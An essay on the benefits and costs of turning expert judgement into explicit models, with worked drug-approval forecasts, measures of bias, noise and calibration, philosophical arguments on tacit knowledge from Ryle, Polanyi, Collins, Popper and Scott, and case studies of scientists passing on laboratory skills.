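# Turning expert judgement into explicit models: benefits, costs and the problem of passing on intuition

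## What it means to turn judgement into a model

Turning expert judgement into an explicit model means writing down a procedure that another person can run in the expert's place. The procedure may be a formula, a set of rules, a chain of probabilities, or a calculation that starts from numbers the expert supplies. Banks use such procedures to score loan applications, hospitals use them to rate the health of newborns, and forecasters use them to split a question about the future into parts and combine the answers. Psychologists have studied the practice since the 1950s, at first by comparing clinicians with simple statistical formulas.

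Interest in turning judgement into explicit models comes from the fact that people often judge well without being able to say how. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect a life-threatening infection in an infant before the blood test came back positive. When researchers asked how they did it, the nurses at first could not say. The science blog Nintil gives the everyday example of a cook who has made a dish many times and can tell when it is done, but can explain little beyond some brownish patches and a certain smell. The philosopher Michael Polanyi's slogan for this was that we can know more than we can tell. Judgement that a person can make reliably but cannot fully explain in words is called tacit judgement.

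Kahneman and Klein adopt the economist Herbert Simon's account of intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation calls up something in memory that provides the answer. A cue is any piece of information about a case that a judge may use, whether or not the judge could name it. A small child, for example, uses valid cues to tell dogs from cats but could not list them. On this account, skill requires surroundings that contain valid cues and enough practice to learn them. Where either is missing, people still have hunches that feel much the same. A stock-picker's hunch can be as hard to put into words as the nurse's and still be worthless, so the fact that a judgement is tacit is not evidence for or against it.

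Epstein (2008) argues in *Why Model?* that anyone who makes a projection is already using a model. The model is usually implicit, with hidden assumptions that nobody has checked for consistency or compared with data. For Epstein, the only choice is whether to write it down. An explicit model is a written procedure that another person can run to get the same answer.

### One forecast, written down

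Suppose a forecaster who follows the drug industry gives a drug a 30% chance of approval within two years. Asked to write the judgement down, she splits it into a 50% chance that the firm files its application in time and a 60% chance of approval if it does.

0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30

The 60% is a conditional probability, the chance of one event given that another has happened. Suppose a critic finds from records that regulators approved 85% of drugs after filing. He changes one number and leaves the other alone.

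0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425

The forecast is now 42.5%, and the two of them know exactly where they differ but not yet who is right. Published success rates depend on how programmes are counted. In its analysis of the years 2006 to 2015, BIO, the American biotechnology trade association, took the number of programmes that advanced from each stage of development and divided it by the number that either advanced or were dropped by their sponsors. This count has no deadline, so it includes as a success a drug that the regulator turns down at first and approves three years later, even though that drug would be a failure for the two-year question. If the forecaster had such delays in mind, her 60% may be more accurate than his 85%. They can now look up how often such delays happen, whereas they had nothing specific to check when all they had was the 30% forecast.

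They can also test what would change the answer. With the critic's figure of 85%, approval is more likely than not only if the chance of timely filing is above about 59%, so they might use another day of research to study the firm's timetable. Epstein counts this testing, called sensitivity analysis, among the main advantages of explicit models, and doubts that anyone can do it with a model kept in their head.

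Drug companies and their investors use longer chains of the same kind. Citeline's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (2024) reports that from 2014 to 2023, 47.3% of programmes in the first phase of human trials got through it, as did 28.0% of those in the second phase and 55.0% of those in the third. Regulators approved 91.8% of the applications that followed. Multiplying these rates gives a drug entering its first trial a 6.7% chance of reaching the market. The rates can be multiplied because each covers only the programmes that reached that stage.

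A chain of conditional probabilities is one of four common forms, and the same drug could go through any of the others.

- A weighted formula turns each cue into a number, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results. The forecaster might give points for a strong trial result and for the firm's past approvals, take some off for a safety warning, and read a probability off the total. The Apgar score for newborns is a very simple formula of this type, with five signs worth up to two points each.
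- If-then rules state what to conclude under which conditions: if the firm has announced no filing date, forecast 15%; if it has, and the trial met its main goal, forecast 70%. Rules can let one cue decide whether another matters at all, which a plain weighted sum cannot do.
- Elicited distributions feed experts' uncertainty into a calculation. Elicitation is a planned procedure for drawing knowledge or probabilities out of an expert, and Morgan, in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* (2014), notes that the result is often a probability distribution, a statement of how likely each possible value is. One expert might give a distribution for the month of filing and another for the length of the review. A computer then draws a value from each, thousands of times over, and counts how often the two add up to less than 24 months. Multiplying that share by the chance of a favourable decision gives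 the forecast.

### What goes wrong without the model

Suppose the forecaster had given only her 30% figure. When she retired, her successor would have her old forecasts but no method for making new ones. If an investor wanted forecasts for six hundred drugs, she would have time for only a fraction of them. And if her forecasts turned out too low on average, nobody, including her, would know what to correct, because they couldn't tell whether she was misjudging firms or regulators.

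The limit on hours has mattered a good deal in practice. Kahneman and Klein see personal loans as a clear case for replacing human judgement, and think lending decisions have become faster, cheaper and fairer now that algorithms have largely taken over from loan officers.

OTexts' *Key principles*, part of a forecasting textbook, describes an Australian example that shows all of these difficulties. The government subsidises prescription medicines at a cost of more than A$7 billion a year, and bases the budget on 672 series of forecasts. Companies forecasting for newly listed medicines had to follow detailed guidelines and document every step. A sub-committee evaluated their forecasts twice, and for some medicines officials compared the forecasts with outcomes after 12 and 24 months. There were no guidelines for forecasting the effects of policy changes. A small team made those forecasts,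 often relying heavily on one person, and often kept little record of the assumptions.

Rob Hyndman, who co-wrote the textbook, evaluated the whole process. He found that human judgement about new listings and new policies gave better forecasts than a statistical model alone, which suggests that writing judgement down need not mean getting rid of it. He also found that a more structured process could make the forecasts more accurate and consistent, especially for policy changes. He recommended guidelines, written assumptions, a second forecaster from another part of the organisation and a review after a year. The textbook gives no error figures, so his findings are an experienced reviewer's assessment and not a measurement.

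### A number, reasons and a procedure

A request to "be explicit" can mean three different things, and people who ask for one often accept another in its place.

The expert may state a probability as a number. This is better than using a word, since "unlikely" can mean 5% to one reader and 40% to another. *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014) treats purely verbal statements of uncertainty as inadequate. Others can score a number once the outcome is known, but the number doesn't show how the expert reached it.

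The expert may give reasons, for example that the firm is slow with paperwork and the trial results were middling. A critic can dispute these reasons, but they do not determine the answer. Two readers who accept both could arrive at 15% and 45% without either making a mistake. The stated reasons may also not be the real ones. Kahneman and Klein, drawing on earlier psychological research, warn that decision makers cannot be expected to explain accurately why they decided as they did.

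The expert may instead state a procedure, meaning a list of inputs and a rule for combining them. Only a procedure lets someone else rerun the forecast, see how changing one part affects the result, or use the same method for the next drug.

A procedure does not remove the tacit part entirely. The forecaster's 50% for timely filing is still a hunch, and another forecaster might say 70%. But the same inputs always give the same output, and the hunches that remain are smaller, each about something definite that a critic can check separately. A formula that uses only recorded facts removes more of the tacit part than a chain of judged probabilities does, and the four forms vary a good deal in how much they remove. Epstein concedes that models do not do away with judgement in policy, though they can make it more considered.

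A procedure also does not have to predict well to count as a model. Epstein gives the example of plate tectonics, which explains earthquakes but does not predict when the next one will happen. People can rerun a bad forecasting formula as easily as a good one, so a model can be explicit without being accurate.

### How to tell whether a judgement is accurate

Much of the research on judges and formulas reports accuracy as a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. A correlation of 1 means that judgements and outcomes rise and fall together in perfect proportion, and 0 means that they show no such relation. Bonnie Wintle and colleagues, in a chapter of Sutherland's *Transforming Conservation* (2022), cite a study of 19,396 observations of horse-race betting. The chances implied by the bets correlated almost perfectly with the horses' actual chances of winning, judged from the race results.

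However, correlation does not show whether forecasts are all too high or too low by the same amount. If a forecaster gives three groups of drugs 10%, 20% and 30% chances of approval, and regulators approve 30%, 40% and 50% of them respectively, the forecasts correlate perfectly with the approval rates even though each is 20 percentage points too low.

Checking calibration reveals that error. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match the frequency of events, so about three in ten of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 30% will happen. Wintle and colleagues describe weather forecasters as strikingly accurate despite their poor reputation, and attribute this to a fairly predictable task with constant feedback. But someone who always gives a 25% chance of two heads from two tosses of a fair coin is also perfectly calibrated, despite knowing nothing about any particular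 pair of tosses. For this reason, forecasting researchers often use the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. The forecaster's 30% would score 0.49 if the drug won approval and 0.09 if it did not.

Error itself has two parts. Bias is the average error and noise is the variability of the errors. Kahneman gives the relation between them in an interview with Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*:

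mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose the right premium for an insurance policy is $50,000, and three underwriters quote $50,000, $60,000 and $70,000. Their errors, in thousands of dollars, are 0, 10 and 20. The average error, or bias, is 10, so the squared bias is 100. The variance of the errors, which is the squared noise, is about 67. The sum of the two, about 167, equals the average of the three squared errors. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, illustrate bias and noise with a shooting range. A biased team's shots cluster away from the bull's-eye, so a spectator could predict where the next will land, while a noisy team's shots scatter.

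An organisation can measure noise without knowing the right answer, by giving the same case to several people who do the same job and comparing their judgements. Kahneman describes an insurance company that did this with its underwriters. Executives expected the judgements to vary by about 10%, but they varied by closer to 55%.

In probability forecasts, however, some variation is good. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) explain this in *Bias, Information, Noise* with a forecaster who estimates the chance that two coin tosses both land heads. If she learns the result of the first toss, she will say 0% after a tail and 50% after a head. This variation is information, because it is correlated with the outcome. If she sees an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first, she gives the same mixture of 0% and 50%, but the variation is pure noise. If she sees no toss but wrongly believes the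 coin lands heads 60% of the time, she always says 36% when the right answer is 25%, which is bias.

Satopää and colleagues applied this three-way split to four years of geopolitical forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. Training in probability, working in teams, and tracking talented forecasters had each improved the forecasts, mainly by reducing noise. This was true even of the training, which was meant to reduce bias. In a companion paper, *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, the same team found that simple averaging of forecasts also works almost entirely by reducing noise. The pattern may not hold for every kind of forecaster. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) applies the split to language models. The version trained on the Brier score gained the most information of any version, and little of its improvement came from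 lower noise.

An explicit model with a fixed rule combines the same inputs in the same way every time, so the combining step adds no noise. Psychologists have taken advantage of this by fitting a formula to a judge's past judgements and using it in place of the judge. But a fixed rule doesn't correct bias, and it will apply a biased weight to every case.

None of these measures can settle a dispute over one forecast, because the evidence has to come from many cases. If the regulator approves the drug, that does not show that 42.5% was a better forecast than 30%. Satopää and colleagues call it difficult, "arguably impossible", to separate bias from noise in forecasts of a single event.

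### What writing it down might cost

People who distrust explicit models expect them to have costs. Each of these is a claim that evidence could support or refute.

- Time: building a model takes hours from experts and analysts, and Morgan warns against treating elicitation as a cheap alternative to doing the research.
- Lost cues: the written version may leave out what the expert notices but cannot name, as a first interview with the neonatal nurses would have done.
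- False precision: 42.5% looks more exact than "about 30%", although one of the two numbers behind it is a round guess.
- Upkeep: conditions change and models go stale, so that a chain built on older drug-trial success rates would now be too optimistic by Citeline's figures, and Kahneman and Klein add that people grow less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge.
- Gaming: people who know the rule can bend its inputs, and the OTexts authors note that when forecasts double as targets, staff may set them low so as to beat them.

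## Arguments from philosophy about unspoken knowledge and open criticism

People who distrust explicit models often cite the philosophers Gilbert Ryle, Michael Polanyi and Hubert Dreyfus, and those who favour them can cite Karl Popper. None of the four measured forecast accuracy. Their arguments are about what a model could capture and what others can do with it, and much less about how well any given model performs.

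### Applying a rule is itself a skill

Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, argued against the idea that acting intelligently means consulting a true statement and then acting on it. He imagines a good chess player who tells a poor one every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The poor player may learn them all by heart and still play badly, because he does not see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it. A further maxim about when to use the others would not help, since he would have to know how to apply that one too. If people had to consult a rule intelligently before every intelligent act, they could never begin to act.

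Philosophers still dispute this regress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out a simple version, which assumes that people must contemplate a piece of knowledge before they can use it. Carl Ginet replied in 1975 that a person leaving a room can use her knowledge that turning the knob and pushing will open the door without thinking about that knowledge. Brian Weatherson revived the regress in 2017 by pointing out that a person can apply the right maxim or the wrong one, and that picking the right one takes intelligence even when she does not do it on purpose. Julia Tanney, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*, objects that replies like Ginet's, which say that knowledge is applied automatically, do not explain why it is applied successfully.

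Little of this matters for explicit models, because hardly anyone thinks that reciting rules is enough. *Acting Automatically* (Hertzberg, 2023) concludes from the regress only that people must be able to use some skills without instructions. These skills can be much simpler than the expert's. A nurse who gives a newborn an Apgar score has to count a pulse and judge skin colour, but she doesn't need the experience of Virginia Apgar, the anaesthetist who devised the score. The philosopher Carlotta Pavese, whose work the encyclopedia describes, compares practical knowledge to a computer program, which breaks a task into the smallest steps that the system can already carry out. A well-written procedure does the same for a person. So the regress rules out a model that needs no skill from its user, but still allows one that lets a novice reach an expert's answers.

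Ryle did not oppose writing rules down. He thought it always possible in principle to explain why a skilled person tends to succeed, and he cited Mrs Beeton's recipes as principles extracted from good practice. He argued that practice comes before the rules that describe it: "Rules, like birds, must live before they can be stuffed." He also held that written rules help only the half-trained, and that people acquire skill through practice that others correct. His argument gives no evidence for this claim about how people learn.

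Hubert Dreyfus built a theory of expertise on a similar idea. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart describe five stages from novice to expert. A novice driver changes gear at a speed the instructor has specified, a more advanced one also listens to the engine, and an expert responds to the whole situation without consulting any rule. The brothers had Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, play a slightly weaker master at five seconds a move while adding up numbers read aloud at about one a second. Kaplan still matched his opponent. This suggests that fluent play does not depend on conscious analysis, although it was an informal demonstration with one player.

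Even if experts stop using rules, a program that follows rules might still match them. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching through moves and scoring positions with an explicit formula, which is nothing like how Kaplan played. Dreyfus's argument is stronger against models built by asking experts for their rules. An expert who no longer uses any may give the interviewer the ones she learned as a beginner. Dreyfus had in mind expert systems, which are programs built from specialists' stated rules. How well they work in practice is an empirical question.

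### What the expert cannot tell and an observer can

Polanyi tried to explain why skilled people cannot report their cues. His example in *The Tacit Dimension* is a familiar face, which we can pick out among a million without being able to say how. *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (Polanyi, 1966), published the same year, distinguishes two kinds of awareness. We have focal awareness of the face, and only subsidiary awareness of the features by which we recognise it. He suggests looking at a finger through a pinhole in a sheet of paper while moving the finger back and forth. The finger seems to swell as it approaches, because the paper hides surroundings that the viewer normally relies on without attending to them.

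Shifting attention to the cues can also disrupt the performance. A pianist who concentrates on his fingers may be unable to play. If the same happens to forecasters, interviewing them about their cues could damage the judgement the interview is meant to record. Polanyi's examples come from perception and bodily skill, however, and do not show that forecasters are affected this way.

Some of his examples tell against the conclusion that many readers draw from him. In experiments by the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary, people saw nonsense syllables, some of which came before an electric shock. They soon showed signs of expecting a shock at the right syllables, yet could not identify those syllables when asked. The experimenters could, of course, because they had the list. Polanyi also gives a formula for staying upright on a bicycle:

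r ∝ v²/α

Here α is the angle of imbalance, v is the speed and r is the radius of the curve that the rider must steer. A rider going twice as fast at the same angle needs four times the radius. The rider cannot state this rule, though a physicist can, and Polanyi says that nobody learns to ride by memorising it. A robot with quick enough reactions might use it.

An analyst with a record of cases and responses may therefore find a rule that the expert cannot report. Polanyi came close to this point when he discussed the kits of noses, mouths and other features that police gave to witnesses. A witness who could not describe a face could still choose the parts that matched it. Polanyi correctly replied that the witness still could not say how she did the matching, but the police got a picture of the face without that explanation.

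Polanyi argued that a "wholly explicit knowledge is unthinkable" because someone always has to understand the words and apply them. A person who has memorised a driving manual, for example, still has to match its words to the pedals in the car. Ryle made much the same point. The argument leaves open how much knowledge a particular model fails to make explicit, and whether that affects the model's accuracy.

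### Three reasons for leaving something unsaid

The sociologist Harry Collins thinks that Polanyi treated several kinds of knowledge as one. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins divides tacit knowledge into three kinds, according to what prevents people from stating it.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could state but don't. They may be keeping it secret, or they may not realise that the listener needs to be told. Suppose the forecaster of drug approvals knows that one firm always announces its filing date late, but has never mentioned it because everyone she works with knows it too. A model-builder can draw out such knowledge by asking the right question. But Collins notes in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* that it comes out a bit at a time, and that until then it feels just like the deeper kinds. He found that much of the knowledge scientists passed on in person when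 they copied a new laser was relational.

Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, like knowing how to balance. Questioning people will not reveal it, but measurement may, and Collins thinks science can explain it in principle. Forecasting involves little of it, except where someone has to read a scan or hear a fault in an engine before there is any numerical data.

People acquire collective tacit knowledge only by living in a community. In Collins's example, a machine can do much of a master baker's work, but judging how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable depends on what people in that society expect of bread. Collins says that nobody can make this kind of knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", though he adds that some genius may prove him wrong tomorrow. A model can record the current standard, such as what drug regulators now treat as convincing evidence,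 but it will not detect changes in that standard, so someone who belongs to the community has to keep the model up to date.

Collins (2001) gave speaking one's native language as an example of an ability that people can pass on only through apprenticeship and unconscious imitation. But language models now write fluently after training on text, without anyone having stated the rules. Training transfers the ability without explaining it, and a critic can find nothing in a network's billions of weights as definite to dispute as the forecaster's 60%.

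In *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, Tim Thornton objects that Collins confuses knowledge with the task it is about. Skilled typists slow down if they consciously follow the rules they learned by. Collins says the slowdown is a fact about humans, not about knowledge, since a machine could type by rule at any speed. Thornton finds it strange that a robot in another building should make a typist's knowledge any less tacit. He seems right about the typist, which matters to anyone training another one. Collins's question of whether a machine could do the task by rule is more useful to someone who only wants the typing done or the forecast made.

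All three kinds usually occur together in one activity, so the question of whether a model can capture an expert's judgement rarely has a single answer. An interview that fails to draw out the expert's cues shows only that she did not state them that day.

### Why a stated theory can improve in other people's hands

In *Objective Knowledge*, Popper argues that knowledge stated in language is no longer part of the person who stated it, and that others can therefore criticise it. While the knowledge stays in someone's head, others can only decide how far to trust that person. In the lecture *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject*, Popper distinguished physical objects, mental states, and a "third world" of theories, problems and arguments considered apart from anyone who believes them. The Society for the Philosophy of Information's *Classic Text in PI Epistemology without a Knowing Subject*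 (2013) credits this lecture with the term "objective knowledge", which became the title of the later book.

A stated theory also has consequences that its author never considered. The drug forecaster split her 30% into a 50% chance of timely filing and a 60% chance of approval after that. If she keeps the second number, she should put approval at no more than 60% even if the firm files tomorrow. She may find this absurd when a colleague points it out.

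This is why Popper's argument concerns groups more than individuals. Writing down her model may not make a forecaster more accurate, and may make her less accurate at first. Suppose her hunches have an average Brier score of 0.20 and her written model scores 0.21, where lower is better. If colleagues find one fault a year and each repair lowers the score by 0.01, the model will score 0.19 after two years. Her hunches might improve as well, but only she can use them, while the model is available to everyone, including people who never met her.

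Popper imagines a disaster that destroys all our machines and everything we have learned, but spares the libraries and our capacity to learn from them. Civilisation could recover, with much suffering. If the libraries were destroyed too, recovery might take thousands of years. Ryle and Polanyi would focus on the condition that we keep our capacity to learn, since a library is no use to people who cannot read it. Their view is compatible with Popper's, because he assumes that capacity when he concludes that the books make an enormous difference.

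Popper shows that people can criticise a model once it is written down. He does not show that anyone will criticise a given model, that the critics will be right, or that its owner will listen. A group can also make a model worse while trying to fix it, for instance by adjusting it after every surprise. And critics can assess only what the author has written down, which may not be what the author relies on.

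### What formal schemes throw away

The political scientist James C. Scott makes the best-known argument that writing knowledge down in a standard form destroys some of it. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), he describes how foresters in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony learned to measure a forest by the timber it would yield, then planted forests to suit the measurements, in rows of a single species, often Norway spruce. The first generation of trees grew very well, but yields then fell, by 20 to 30% in some places, because the old mixed forest had maintained the soil in ways the measurements left out. The damage took about a century to become clear.

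Scott uses the Greek word *mētis* for the local, practical knowledge that such schemes ignore. He points to the work-to-rule strike as evidence that formal rules depend on it. When Paris taxi drivers wanted to protest, they brought traffic to a halt by following every regulation in the traffic code, which had never fully described how people drove.

However, not all of this knowledge is hard to state. Scott recounts that Squanto, a Native American, is said to have advised settlers in New England to plant maize when the oak leaves were the size of a squirrel's ear. The leaves respond to the same weather as the soil, so the rule works in a late spring or a cold valley, where a date in an almanac fails. This is excellent local knowledge, and it is also an explicit rule that a child could follow. In Collins's terms it was relational, since an almanac-maker lost it by choosing a format with room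 only for dates.

Scott also limits the argument by tracing the great disasters, such as forced collectivisation in the Soviet Union, to a combination of four things: a simplified administrative picture of society, excessive confidence in scientific planning, a state willing to use force, and a population too weak to resist. A forecasting model that people are free to ignore has at most the first two. If people can object, as Popper assumes, they have some chance of restoring the missing cue. Scott also chose his cases because they failed, so they cannot show how often a formal scheme does worse than the local judgement it replaces.

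He does identify a weakness in open criticism, though. A missing cue is harder to spot than a wrong number, which is in the model for anyone to see. The people best placed to notice the omission may be villagers or ward nurses, whom the model's owners never thought to ask.

### Intuition about the distant future

Kahneman and Klein offer a way to tell a good hunch from a bad one, which none of these arguments provides. They say that skill requires valid cues and enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. They do not count a person's confidence as evidence.

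Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so his hunches came true because he was infecting them. Kahneman and Klein also warn that people can be skilled at some parts of their job and not at others, without knowing which. For example, an analyst who is good at guessing whether a firm will file next month may feel just as sure about the drug industry in 2045.

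Forecasts for decades ahead do badly on both conditions. Kahneman and Klein doubt that the regularities exist for long-range political forecasting. They ask readers to imagine the twentieth century if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. Even where there are regularities, nobody gets enough practice. If a forecaster gives 70% to each of 20 unrelated events and 14 of them happen, the forecaster looks perfectly calibrated, but at least 14 would happen about 6% of the time even if every event were a coin toss. A weather forecaster gets 20 outcomes in three weeks, while someone who forecasts ten years ahead waits a decade for the first batch. If one recession decides half of that batch, 20 outcomes provide much less information than 20 independent ones would.

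In *Expert judgment in climate science*, Majszak and Jebeile (2023) defend the use of intuition. Climate scientists use judgement to choose which processes a model includes, and to widen the range of projections, since the available models are only the ones that research groups happened to offer. They also use it for tipping points, where data are scarce. Majszak and Jebeile accept that this judgement is opaque, perhaps more so than a computer simulation. They think it can still rank above the models because an expert connects many lines of evidence that no single model contains. They would justify trusting an expert by her competence and record of success.

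The difficulty is that Majszak and Jebeile count a judgement as successful if it answers the question at hand in line with the expert's present knowledge, even if it is not true. A long record of such successes is not feedback in Kahneman and Klein's sense, and the typhoid doctor could have claimed one. They also observe that climate scientists seldom use structured elicitation, except for tipping points, so there is no firm record of how the judgements arose. Outsiders therefore can't check the judgements against outcomes or examine the reasoning behind them.

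A long-range model lacks feedback for the same reason the expert does, so these arguments are not a reason to trust it. Its more limited advantage is that people can score any parts that concern the next year or two and criticize the rest, because they are written down. Only evidence can show whether this improves the final number, and that evidence is hard to get for forecasts that have not yet come due.

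### Letting argument and intuition correct each other

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has described how someone might improve their intuitions when the world gives little feedback. Suppose an economist uses a simple textbook model to work out how a steel tariff affects employment. After many such exercises, she can guess the model's result without doing the calculation. She can then use these quick guesses to pick out the complications that seem likely to change the answer, such as workers being slow to change jobs, and work through only those. This improves her guesses, and she can repeat the process. Christiano believes that most of his own intuitions about the future came from this process. He thinks "99% of the important stuff happens" in the change to the intuitions during each round, and that the change to the answer is minor.

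He extends the idea to disagreements. Two people who differ on a large question may differ on more sub-questions than they could settle. So they take their biggest disagreement, break it down, take the biggest disagreement within that, and continue until they reach a claim simple enough for an observer to judge. Settling that claim advances the argument and also tests their intuitions, because at least one of them learns that an intuition was wrong. Both then adjust their views, including how far they trust each other, and start again from the top.

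The method brings out only what was already implicit in the starting assumptions, a weakness Christiano acknowledges. If the textbook is wrong about how firms respond to tariffs, a hundred exercises will give the economist a fast, confident but wrong intuition. Likewise, the two disputants learn to predict what the observer will come to believe, which may not be true. Christiano also says he has little empirical evidence that the approach works.

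A forum post, *Models vs beliefs*, adds that a person's model and their belief can properly differ. Its author, a basketball fan, has a rough model of what makes a good player that ranks Draymond Green's best years about 45th this century. The analyst Ben Taylor ranks them 22nd. If forced to bet, the author would say 22nd, because he trusts Taylor's judgement more than his own model. Forecasters use the term "all-things-considered forecast" for the number a person settles on after adjusting a model by judgement.

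The post argues that people should also share what their models predict, since a discussion in which everyone defers to Taylor would make no progress. Sharing these predictions also helps prevent a statistical error. If nine fans with their own models all report 22nd out of respect for Taylor, a reader who averages the ten rankings will think that ten people reached that view independently, when only one did. If they report their models' answers too, the reader can see that Taylor is the exception and ask what he knows that they don't. In an invented example in the comments, the author starts with a model that counts only shooting and passing and ranks Green 500th. After hearing Taylor on the importance of defence, he adds it and gives passing more weight, and Green rises to 325th. The remaining gap shows him that the model is still missing something, although he may not be able to say what.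 One commenter warns against letting a model replace judgement that a person cannot put into words, since people then apply a favourite theory to cases it was never meant for.

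## Studies of experts passing on what they know

The philosophers' arguments don't establish how much of a skill is lost when one person tries to teach it to another. Several researchers have studied real attempts and found that experts' own accounts often leave out something important, but that other people can sometimes recover it.

### Copying a laser from published papers

Around 1970, laboratories in several countries were trying to build a new kind of gas laser called the TEA laser. A Canadian defence laboratory had one working in 1968, but official secrecy delayed the announcement until 1970. The device was fairly small and cheap, with equipment costing between £500 and £2,000. Someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

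For *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) interviewed physicists at seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to, and later at the five North American laboratories that had helped them. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, published or unpublished, although several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had taken part in an exchange of staff. Many failed after their first visit and had to go back.

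Some of this was deliberate. A physicist at the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always contains enough to show that you have done the work, but never enough to let anyone else do it. Others answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. These physicists could have written down what they knew, so it was what Collins later called relational knowledge.

Other omissions were unintentional. In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins describes people who tried to build a laser from a circuit diagram that showed a line running from a capacitor to an electrode. The capacitor was big and heavy, so they put it on the bench and ran a lead up to the electrode. The long lead had too much inductance, which resists sudden changes in current, and the laser did not work. People who had visited another laboratory had seen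 the capacitor held close to the electrode on a metal frame, and they built a frame too. One more sentence in an article would have solved the problem, but at the time people did not realise that the length of the lead mattered.

Experts also passed on requirements that did not matter. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A laboratory that tried to follow this advice could not overcome the difficulties. Another British laboratory filed the shapes roughly from templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimates that sharing this information could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000. The builders did not fully understand their own lasers, and one builder had four contradictory theories of how they worked.

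Collins's study covers a few laboratories in the first years of a new kind of laser, when researchers published mainly to claim priority. A much more detailed article appeared later, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. When Collins wrote, an American laboratory was trying to build a laser from that article, and had begun by telephoning its authors to check the measurements. His study therefore shows that the early papers were not enough to build the laser from, but leaves open whether a more detailed paper could be.

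### Measuring how long a sapphire rings

*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes a similar problem with a measurement. The quality factor, or Q, of a material measures how slowly its vibrations die away after someone strikes it. A bell that rings for a long time has a high Q. Physicists wanted mirrors with a very high Q for detecting gravitational waves, and for about 20 years a group at Moscow State University had reported values for sapphire of up to 400 million. Until 1999 nobody elsewhere had measured more than about 50 million, and some Western physicists doubted the Russian results.

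The experimenters hang a small sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, set it vibrating and time how long the vibration takes to die away. Energy can escape into the thread, the clamp that holds it or the remaining air. Mistakes therefore nearly always make the reading too low.

In the summer of 1998, physicists from Glasgow University spent a week in Moscow, and soon afterwards a Russian physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high reading. In June 1999 Checkhov came back, and after another week of work the team measured a Q of over 100 million. One of the Glasgow physicists later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

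Much of what the Glasgow team learned by watching Checkhov was easy to state afterwards. He hung the crystal on a very short thread, which made the thread less likely to vibrate in time with the crystal and drain its energy. He used fine Chinese silk, where the Glasgow team had used steel piano wire. For trial runs he spent half as long pumping out the air, and kept the best vacuum for the final measurement. Above all, he was patient. He would go on making tiny adjustments for days, whereas the Glasgow team were inclined to accept a reading once they had got it several times in a morning.

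Some of this was already in print. A book by the Moscow group contained a diagram with a very short thread, but readers could easily take it for a schematic drawing. The book also recommended a film of fat, such as pork fat, where the thread touched the crystal, but it gave no amount, and there are no good words for the right amount. Too much grease made the crystal wobble, and too little made the thread stick and slip. Checkhov sometimes greased the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow team copied this and found it worked only for people with the right kind of skin.

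Collins uses the term "mismatched salience" for cases in which the expert doesn't realise that the learner needs to be told something and the learner doesn't know to ask. Written instructions can therefore fail even when they contain the missing fact, because the reader can't tell that it matters. Collins doesn't think any of the knowledge in this case was the kind people acquire only by growing up in a community, since the two groups already shared a scientific language.

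He also suggests improving the written version by reporting how hard the work was, for example that the first success took 17 months and 165 runs, and that each new sample now takes about seven runs. A reader who knew this would not give up after ten failures, or accept the first steady reading.

Personal contact is not always necessary. In July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported that it had reproduced the Russian result independently. Contact is also not always enough. Nintil describes Fogbank, a material used in nuclear weapons, which American manufacturers had to recreate decades after it was last made. They had the original instructions and could talk to people who had worked on the project, yet it took them many years and millions of dollars. The original process had depended on an impurity that nobody on the first team knew about, so no interview could have revealed it.

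Trying to copy a procedure can reveal unstated knowledge. In *Replication after Collins*, Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues (2026) studied psychologists repeating earlier experiments and found that replicating experiments makes researchers reflect on what counts as the same experiment and on the role of tacit knowledge. The owner of a forecasting model could test it similarly by asking someone else to run it from the written version and noting where they get stuck.

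### Why people's explanations can be wrong

The physicists left things out, but most of what they said was true. Psychologists have found that people can also be wrong about why they made a judgement. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the researchers asked whether position might have made a difference, nearly everyone denied it.

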